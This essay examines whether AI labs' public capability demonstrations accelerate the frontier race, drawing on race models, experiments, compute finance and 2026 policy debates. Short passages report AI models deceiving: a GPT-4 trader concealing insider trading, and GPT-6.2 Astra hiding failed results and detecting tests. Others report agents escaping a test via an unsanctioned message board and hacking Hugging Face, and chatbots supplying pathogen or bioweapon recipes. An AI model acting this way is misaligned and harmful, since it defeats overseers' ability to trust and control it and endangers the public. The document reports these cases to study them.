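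In Kocourek's model, firms can choose whether to reveal a breakthrough in a way that their rivals can verify. Examples include a video of a working prototype and SpaceX's rocket launches, which show what a machine can do without explaining how. Firms reveal a breakthrough immediately only when research is so slow that the rival will probably be stuck for a long time. When research is easy, they keep quiet, because the rival will soon catch up and would then try harder if it knew the race was close. Frontier labs have recently tended to match each other's new abilities in months rather than years, so a demonstration is unlikely to scare off a lab's main competitors, though it might persuade a small start-up to work on something else.

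Software firms were notorious for announcing products long before they were ready, and some management scholars have suggested that the firms did this to make rivals abandon similar projects. Barry Bayus and colleagues looked at 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. They found that 60% reached the market at least six months after the announcement, and 22% at least a year after.

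More research does not necessarily mean less safety. Kocourek's firms and Lerner's disk drive makers could not cause a catastrophe, so their behavior can show when competitors try harder but not when they take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* addresses risk-taking more directly by analyzing rival states with risky technologies. A follower that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a large visible lead might make everyone safer. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

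### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) reported how people behaved in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person running a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round: 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent played Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further received a prize of 100 units, and tied players each received half.

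Playing Unsafe also made it more likely that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race kept their earnings from the rounds and faced no setback.

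Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered their main hypotheses. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The clearest result was that people copied each other. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind was weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out each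 player's first choice. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to play Unsafe again.

Patterns that researchers find after their main hypotheses fail are more likely to be flukes, and Fernández Domingos and Han label theirs as exploratory. They also caution against treating the patterns as causal, because a player's position depends on what both players did earlier. The rules may also have produced some of the effect. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose risked little by playing Unsafe. A similar problem arises with real labs if most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people, but the experiment had no third parties to harm.

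The copying result is also an imperfect fit for demonstrations, because participants saw their opponent choose Unsafe, whereas a launch event shows what a model can do and seldom which tests the lab skipped. A closer parallel would be a rival releasing a powerful model without a system card, since everyone could see that it had skipped that work. A lab watching a launch is more like the participants who learned that they were behind, and the evidence is weakest for that group.

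*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same game with language models as players. The models had no common response to being ahead or behind, and some could recite the rules but lost track of the score. These results therefore don't help much in deciding whether the human pattern is real.

### How much of the speed comes from competition

The models so far show the direction of the pressure but not its size. Gan tries to quantify it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). The paper models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. The sooner a lab finishes, the better its chance of winning a large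 commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

In Gan's main scenario, three competing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share for all three to maximize their joint value, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

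The difference arises because labs compete for the prize and because each lab takes into account only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for the industry. These two forces multiply each other, so the importance of the contest depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and then removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. In a milder scenario, where racing leads to catastrophe 25% of the time, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, for an average of 44%.

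None of these figures is a measurement, and the 91% is misleading when quoted alone. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs would use half of their computing power for research. Gan then set the strength of the contest high enough to make them do so. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain that much racing, not how strong it is. For takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, produces the assumed behavior.

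Gan's model does not include demonstrations or let labs respond to news about each other, but demonstrations could affect how much a head start is worth. In the main scenario, a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5. If the contest is half as sensitive to timing, the takeoff period lengthens to 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. If it is twice as sensitive, the labs put everything they can into research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% chance of catastrophe. A demonstration that immediately shows customers and investors who is ahead could plausibly make the contest more sensitive to timing, but nobody has measured this effect.

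Gan also considers labs that immediately publish all their research findings. These labs slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none can get ahead of the others. A typical demonstration has nearly the opposite effect, because rivals learn that they are behind but not how to catch up.

### Labs choose what their rivals see

In *Racing to the Precipice*, public information is always correct, and participants in the experiment saw their opponent's exact progress after every round. But real labs learn about their rivals partly from demonstrations those rivals stage, which could make a race more or less dangerous than the models imply.

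Suppose again that the two teams have an enmity of 1, and that the leader's true lead is 0.4. If a polished demonstration by the follower convinces the leader that its lead is only 0.2, the leader will halve its safety level, and the chance of disaster will rise from 60% to 80% although neither team has become more capable. Exaggeration by the leader can have the opposite effect. A leader that is 0.2 ahead but persuades the follower that the gap is 0.4 can double its safety level, provided that the follower gives up. Khrushchev was counting on something like this, and the American response shows how badly it can go wrong. Overestimating an opponent can also speed up a race when nobody intends it. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

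Rival labs are harder to fool than most audiences. Their engineers build similar systems, know the usual tricks and can test a model themselves as soon as it is released. Collins and Pinch write that "distance lends enchantment", and these engineers are too close to the work to be easily impressed. The risk of overreaction is greatest when a lab shows a model that outsiders can't use, or when executives and investors respond before their engineers can check it.

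Rivals can also learn from a lab's decision to speak at all. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability in its own system. Ding's example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. A warning helps people protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the lab has made progress, because dangerous abilities are more common in advanced models.

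In Ding's model, advanced labs are more likely to keep quiet about evidence of danger because they have the most to lose if a rival speeds up. Suppose that 60% of the labs that find such evidence are advanced, and that a rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the lab giving the warning is advanced. If rivals sped up after every warning, so many advanced labs might stay silent that rivals would no longer have reason to react. Instead, rivals speed up after only some warnings, and just enough advanced labs keep quiet that only half of the warnings come from advanced labs. If a government paid labs to report dangers, there would be more warnings, and rivals would speed up after a larger share of them. Ding notes that the effect reverses when the lab's lead is too large to overcome, because news of its progress then discourages the rival.

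Ding deliberately leaves out any direct display of capability, which is the main content of most demonstrations. When labs do display capability directly, selection probably works the other way, since labs with impressive results have the most to show. This is hard to explain with race models, which often imply that a lab in a close race should hide its progress. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing their breakthroughs. Frontier labs are competing for enormous rewards and hold launch events anyway, probably because they gain enough from investors, customers and recruits to outweigh the disadvantage of alerting their rivals. Models with only two competitors and no other audience leave those gains out, so they predict poorly how often labs will demonstrate, even if they are right about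 how rivals respond.

Some race theorists think labs know too little about what the others are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that would each prefer to stop developing a dangerous technology once the risk is high enough, but only if the other stops too. If each can see immediately when the other has stopped, the race ends at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, faster information can at first make things worse, because each is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

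*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again, and finds that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can keep its new abilities secret until it deploys them can build a lead before its rival can respond, so it has more to gain by breaking an understanding to go slowly.

These results don't contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, because they concern a different kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues ask what happens when competitors learn how capable the others are and then choose their precautions once. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether competitors can tell if the others are holding back, and respond if they aren't. Demonstrations reveal capability much better than they reveal restraint. When a lab has shown nothing new for six months, its rivals can't tell whether it has slowed down, has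 run into difficulties or is preparing its next launch.

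## The view that money and computing power drive the race regardless

The economic view of the race starts from the fact that a lab that stops giving demonstrations still has to pay for its computers. Labs and their partners order chips and data centers long in advance, promise to pay for them whatever happens, and then need better models to earn the money back. If a lab was already going as fast as its chips allowed, what its engineers concluded from a rival's launch event would matter little.

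### Bills that labs must pay

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects, mostly AI data centers and the equipment inside them, in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (2026) puts their planned spending for the full year at $720 billion to $740 billion, nearly three times the level of two years before.

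These spending plans hardly changed between July and October, a busy period for launches that included GPT-6 Astra in September. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, Microsoft cut its figure by the same amount because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and Amazon and Google changed nothing. The four companies had raised their plans by roughly $80 billion earlier in the year, so the budgets can change, but the Astra launch had no visible effect on them.

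The labs' own obligations are also very large. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had committed to as much as $750 billion of computing, and that it must pay much of this however little its customers use. An amended filing soon afterward gave a figure of $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate $895.4 billion is about 13 years of revenue.

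Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, and many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

Lenders committed much of the money before the revenue existed. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, including about $34.5 billion for racks of Google's TPU chips. A company set up only for this deal borrows the money, buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent. The chip supplier Broadcom has promised to absorb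 much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The racks arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and a rival's launch during that time does not change the delivery dates or the rent.

Large computing bills give a lab a reason to work faster, even though it must pay them either way, because running the computers adds little to the cost of owning them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the owner spreads the up-front cost over five years, an idle year wastes $7.6 billion of capacity and saves at most $0.9 billion. A lab that delays a model for testing can use its computers for customers or other research, so the delay costs less than these figures imply. But the lab still has to make its payments in the meantime, and it may need the new model's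 revenue to do so.

### Why a lead earns little for long

A lab can't repay its debts slowly from an old model, because AI prices fall too fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. On average, that price fell by a factor of 13 each year. An OpenAI model released in January 2025 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

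The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, compared with 32% a quarter two years later. At the early rate, work that first costs $100 costs $34 three months later and less than $12 after six. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology drive the price down. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. Even so, a lab that didn't improve its models for a year would probably have few abilities it could still charge a premium for.

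The cost of running the newest models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). A lab therefore needs more computing power to produce each new ability, and has only a short time to profit from it.

Competitors are also closely matched. Stanford's institute for AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the top four companies, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, were within 22 points of one another on Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers. At that gap, voters would prefer the leader's answer to the fourth-place company's only about 53% of the time. Epoch AI found that the best free, open models that can run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

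Businesses can switch to cheaper models, a risk that Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic had also gained from customers' willingness to change suppliers. In April 2026, it passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp.

In *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), You and Bye estimate that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The total is not quite comparable to other companies' sales, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud providers and OpenAI counts only its share. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for computing power, which makes AI better. They suggest that the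 growth may have come from coding agents, which became good enough for much wider use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

This loop doesn't require launch events. Labs also have little need to attract customers while computing power is scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending wasn't buying enough capacity to meet demand.

### Founders, governments and leaks

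Some of the pressure is personal rather than financial. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to work at OpenAI, and the hostility between him and Sam Altman is well known. In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told his staff to hurry out a competing product, according to four people who spoke to Reuters for *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. If the account is right, OpenAI rushed the release because of a rumor, since Anthropic had not shown its chatbot to the public.

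Amodei's Anthropic and Altman's OpenAI also raced to sell shares. Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI followed a week later. Amodei has complained that some players are "YOLO-ing", or gambling recklessly, with their spending. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Tae Kim takes this as a reference to Altman. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026), Murgia blames the split between the companies for a "race-like dynamic". But personal rivalry can also make a demonstration more provocative. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, told Reuters that whenever either company releases something, people bet that the other will soon follow.

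Rivalry between the United States and China adds political support for speed. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins". Technology lobbyists have used the same argument against state regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), published in the online publication Lawfare, collects these statements to criticize them.

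People who hold this view also argue that a lab can lose its lead without any public demonstrations, because knowledge spreads between competitors in other ways. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers. In 2025, for example, Meta hired people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese labs collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

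Arbel and Tokson's most important example, however, did involve a public demonstration. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without disclosing its methods. Much as race theorists would expect, rivals still learned from the release itself that letting a model work through a problem at length before answering improved its results, and they could now pursue a goal they knew was achievable. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

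### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson mainly argue that "race" is the wrong word because AI has no finish line like the space race's Moon landing. A country that gets ahead gains a temporary advantage, but its methods spread and its progress often helps competitors catch up. Few AI products become more valuable as more people use them, an effect that helped earlier technology companies stay dominant. They think an American lead is worth having, but that it no more justifies an exemption from ordinary regulation than a lead in any other industry would.

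This argument undermines the version of the economic view in which companies spend enormous sums to win a permanent monopoly. It fits better with a market in which being first earns a modest, brief reward and stopping is ruinous. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) also judged a winner-take-all market unlikely, but added that momentum matters at the margins. Such a market can be as hard on safety work as a race for monopoly, because no lab ever reaches a point where it has won and can slow down.

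The labs may still think there is something to win. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails, and that it does not intend to slow down alone. If AI that improves itself compounds quickly enough, a small lead could become a lasting one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because returns usually diminish and because limited supplies of chips and electricity would hold the leader back, but this is a forecast, and labs act on their own forecasts.

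Arbel and Tokson accept that beliefs matter, and warn that the idea of a race may be self-fulfilling because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. A demonstration that convinces officials that China is close behind, or just ahead, could add to this cycle. Their article therefore gives less support than it first seems to for the claim that demonstrations are irrelevant.

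### What the view predicts

If chips set the pace, labs would base their release dates on when the computers arrive and training ends, and would choose those dates long before a rival's launch. Internal schedules would be better evidence of this than the timing of public releases. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, shortly after Google launched Gemini 3, but people dispute whether Google's launch brought the date forward.

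If money and computing power drive the race, labs with similar computing power should also advance at the same speed however much they demonstrate publicly. This is hard to check, because outsiders mostly measure a lab's progress by what it releases. The closest test is the overall trend. Epoch AI found that the frontier score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen steadily by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024. A steady rise through so many launches is what we would expect if the economic view were right, but labs that constantly reacted to each other could also produce one.

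Other evidence fits this view less well. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic almost certainly had far less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, yet by spring 2026 Anthropic led on Arena and in business customers. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but Alibaba and DeepSeek were in Arena's top tier. Money and computing power may determine how fast the whole field advances without determining who leads it.

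A lab's plans are more flexible than its long leases suggest. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, which turned an operating profit into a loss of $567 million. It may have needed the capacity mainly to serve customers, but a lab that can get that much computing in a few months could also speed up a training run after a rival's launch.

### Where the money comes from

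The view's main weakness is that it takes the investment as given, when someone had to decide that AI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI traces the boom in spending on computing, now approaching $1 trillion a year, to the launch of ChatGPT. If demonstrations help attract the money, they drive the race indirectly, even if no lab changes its schedule because of one.

Defenders of the view can answer that ChatGPT was a product people used, and that its revenue would have attracted investors without any publicity. You and Bye report that OpenAI's revenue was about $28 million in 2022 and reached an annual rate of $1 billion at some point in 2023. Lenders also want more assurance than an impressive video can give. Most of those who financed Anthropic's chips were protected by a promise from Broadcom, and those who lent the last $4.5 billion without it demanded 8.5% interest, compared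 with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Tae Kim reports that OpenAI emphasized its advantage in computing power when it sought investors.

Shareholders have no such protection. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers were paying largely for models that did not exist yet, and the capabilities Anthropic had already shown were some of the best evidence they had about those models. Any effect on the race would take a year or more to appear, because someone must first turn the money into working data centers. A launch could therefore have no effect on a rival's plans for the next quarter but still help determine how fast both labs can move in 2028.

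## The view that labs should show what their systems can do

Labs argue that secrecy would be worse than showing what their systems can do. This is their reply to the objection that, if demonstrations help fund the race, a lab worried about the race's speed has an obvious reason to stop giving them. OpenAI argues that society copes better with many small, visible steps than with one large, hidden one, and calls this approach iterative deployment. Anthropic relies more on the argument that officials and the public become more careful once they have seen what a dangerous system can do.

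### Many small steps

OpenAI was releasing models in stages before it had a name for the practice. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

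When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it gave developers access through a service it could monitor. It had worried most about political disinformation, but *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022) reported that real misuse had included advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. This is good evidence for the approach, because OpenAI learned from actual users about kinds of misuse that had not been its main worry.

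OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in November 2022 as the latest step in its iterative deployment. Sam Altman explained the reasoning three months later in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, writing that "a gradual transition gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening." He also argued that starting early would keep later progress slower, because if labs held back while factories kept making chips, unused computing power would pile up and whoever finally used it might advance very suddenly.

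OpenAI revised the argument in *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (March 2025). It no longer expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, so it argued that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. It attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its earlier view. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected that the release had already been an example of iterative deployment. He feared that the company was setting up a burden of proof that would require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before people could act.

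Both versions rest on the assumption that a small step for the lab is also small for everyone else. But ChatGPT reached roughly 100 million users in about two months, even though its underlying model was only a modest improvement on ones that developers had been using for months. When the podcaster Lex Fridman told Altman in 2024 that OpenAI's progress looked like a series of leaps, Altman answered that perhaps the company should release its models even more gradually.

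People also need time to adjust between the steps. Suppose schools, courts and security teams take three months to adjust to each new model, and a new one arrives every two months. After a year they have had 12 months to do 18 months of adjusting, and they fall further behind with every release.

A deeper problem is that the comparison between a gradual route and a sudden one leaves out the releases' effect on the overall pace. If ChatGPT set off the boom in computing investment, as Epoch AI believes, the most famous release in OpenAI's iterative deployment sped up the later ones. The extra chips bought in that boom would also make it hard to argue that starting early keeps progress slow.

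Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, reported in August that OpenAI was pausing development of some models while it worked through possible misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI called the pauses "pacing".

### Showing officials the danger

At the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, members of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce presented an experiment by Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. GPT-4 played a trader at a struggling, fictional investment firm. It received a tip about a merger and a warning that trading on such information was illegal. In most runs it bought the shares anyway and then hid the real reason from its manager. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the BBC that his team had to search for a while to find such a scenario,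 which he considered slightly reassuring. Delegates who saw only the finished example could easily have missed how much searching it took.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at the summit, and Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The demonstration can't have caused either, because diplomats had negotiated the declaration beforehand and Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, had announced the institute six days before the summit began. He opened that speech with a hopeful example, an AI project he had seen that morning at an eye hospital.

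A private showing earlier that year may have had more influence. Anthropic had hired Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, to test its chatbot. According to Bloomberg, he brought a White House briefing a box of test tubes holding ingredients that someone could have assembled into a pandemic pathogen. A chatbot had given him the recipe. President Biden's executive order on AI that October directed agencies to develop screening for orders of synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts had wanted such screening for years, so the briefing could at most have sped it up.

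Other demonstrations drew immediate objections. At a closed Senate forum in September 2023, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said his colleagues had spent $800 removing the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 model, which then gave them instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such instructions online. To judge the danger, people needed to know how much the model added to what someone could do with a search engine, and one alarming answer could not show that.

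Officials acted much more directly in 2026. According to the campaign group PauseAI, the AI Security Institute found Claude Mythos's hacking abilities unprecedented. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that businesses "should be worried". In the United States, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials judged its abilities similar. These are the best examples of a dangerous ability leading to caution, although the British finding came from a government test rather than a lab's demonstration.

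Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of whether officials who watch a frightening demonstration go on to regulate more strictly, and the closest experiments used written messages. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy and found that a story attracted about as much interest as expert information, and that both did better than a plain message. They measured interest by clicks and sign-ups, which are weak evidence of how legislators would vote. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that headlines about AI catastrophes made people in the United States and Britain more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias.

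Polls provide a rough before-and-after comparison. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, and 52% were in August 2023. Many of them had tried a chatbot by then, but they had also heard prominent researchers warn of human extinction, and the poll can't separate the effects of the two.

### What changed minds in 2026

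The political turn of 2026 is a better test, because many of the people who called for restraint wrote down their reasons. In June, Amodei based his argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on abilities that anyone could observe. He wrote that models had struggled to produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now did most of the programming at the big AI companies. He saw similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics.

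The employees' letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", warned that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" as AI takes over more AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It also said that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. For these reasons, its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not ask for a pause.

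A copy of the list saved that day in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the momentum to a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities". Public results may therefore have helped build support for the letter, even though its case did not depend on any one of them.

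By September, Amodei (2026) had an accident to cite when he called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. This was one of his two reasons for the call. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

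Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the weaker models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers now have something to study if development slows. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

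In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. Labs would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. Speed limits would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, for example by making a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The government could also block risky training. Amodei mentioned that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain", but named no single demonstration as the reason for the new rules. He still opposed a general pause, because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and because he believed it could be built safely.

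The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, used a similar mixture of evidence when he spoke to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute and said that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also said that people at the labs were themselves "becoming worried". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that AI tools had probably enabled a recent attack on the government department that pays pensions and benefits.

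*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) describes the evidence in the institute's letter. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra and found that it hid failed results from reviewers. The model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, which leaves some doubt about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

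These cases support disclosure more than launch events. Burnham and Amodei were moved by an accident, crime reports, test results and figures about how labs use their own models. OpenAI would surely have preferred the Hugging Face incident not to happen, so nobody could dismiss it as a performance. A lab could publish this kind of information without filming a video. Iterative deployment would not have revealed much of it, because the agents escaped during a test and the automation of research happens inside the labs, where customers can't see it.

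### Warnings that sell

Critics have said since GPT-2 that when a lab calls its model dangerous, it is also calling it powerful. Both messages appeared within a week in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra amid talk of a "generational leap", and days later Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Pachocki believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

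Amodei attracts the same suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him about the dangers of a commercial race but noted that Anthropic was winning it, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Quartz had called an earlier essay of his "a positioning statement". Siegler lists other cynical reasons the labs may want pacing: to shut out new competitors, bring their spending under control, or hide a shortage of computing power.

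One reply is that the speakers are sincere. The commentator saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge of self-interest and sees a speaker who feels obliged to describe what he expects. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in September that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%, which is hard to see as good marketing. But sincere warnings still affect investors, who may hear only that the technology is extraordinarily powerful.

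A better reply is to judge a warning by what the lab gives up to make it. Publishing an essay requires little sacrifice, whereas withholding a model means losing sales, and Amodei says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead. By that standard, his proposals are a weaker signal than they appear. He writes that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is sensible policy but also what a leading company would want. A lab risks more by accepting embedded evaluators, who may find something embarrassing. Even then, the lab keeps some control. Liam Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in one evaluator's report.

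A warning can also be true even if the lab giving it stands to gain. The AI Security Institute, which sells no models, reached a similar conclusion, though it relied partly on figures from the labs.

### Officials who want to win

A demonstration may convince a government that AI is powerful without convincing it to be careful. In July 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in front of journalists and foreign observers, including some from the Soviet Union. The first bomb missed its aim point and left most of the target ships afloat. The reporter William Laurence thought the public had lost much of its awe of the weapon. Soviet scientists kept working on their own bomb and tested it three years later.

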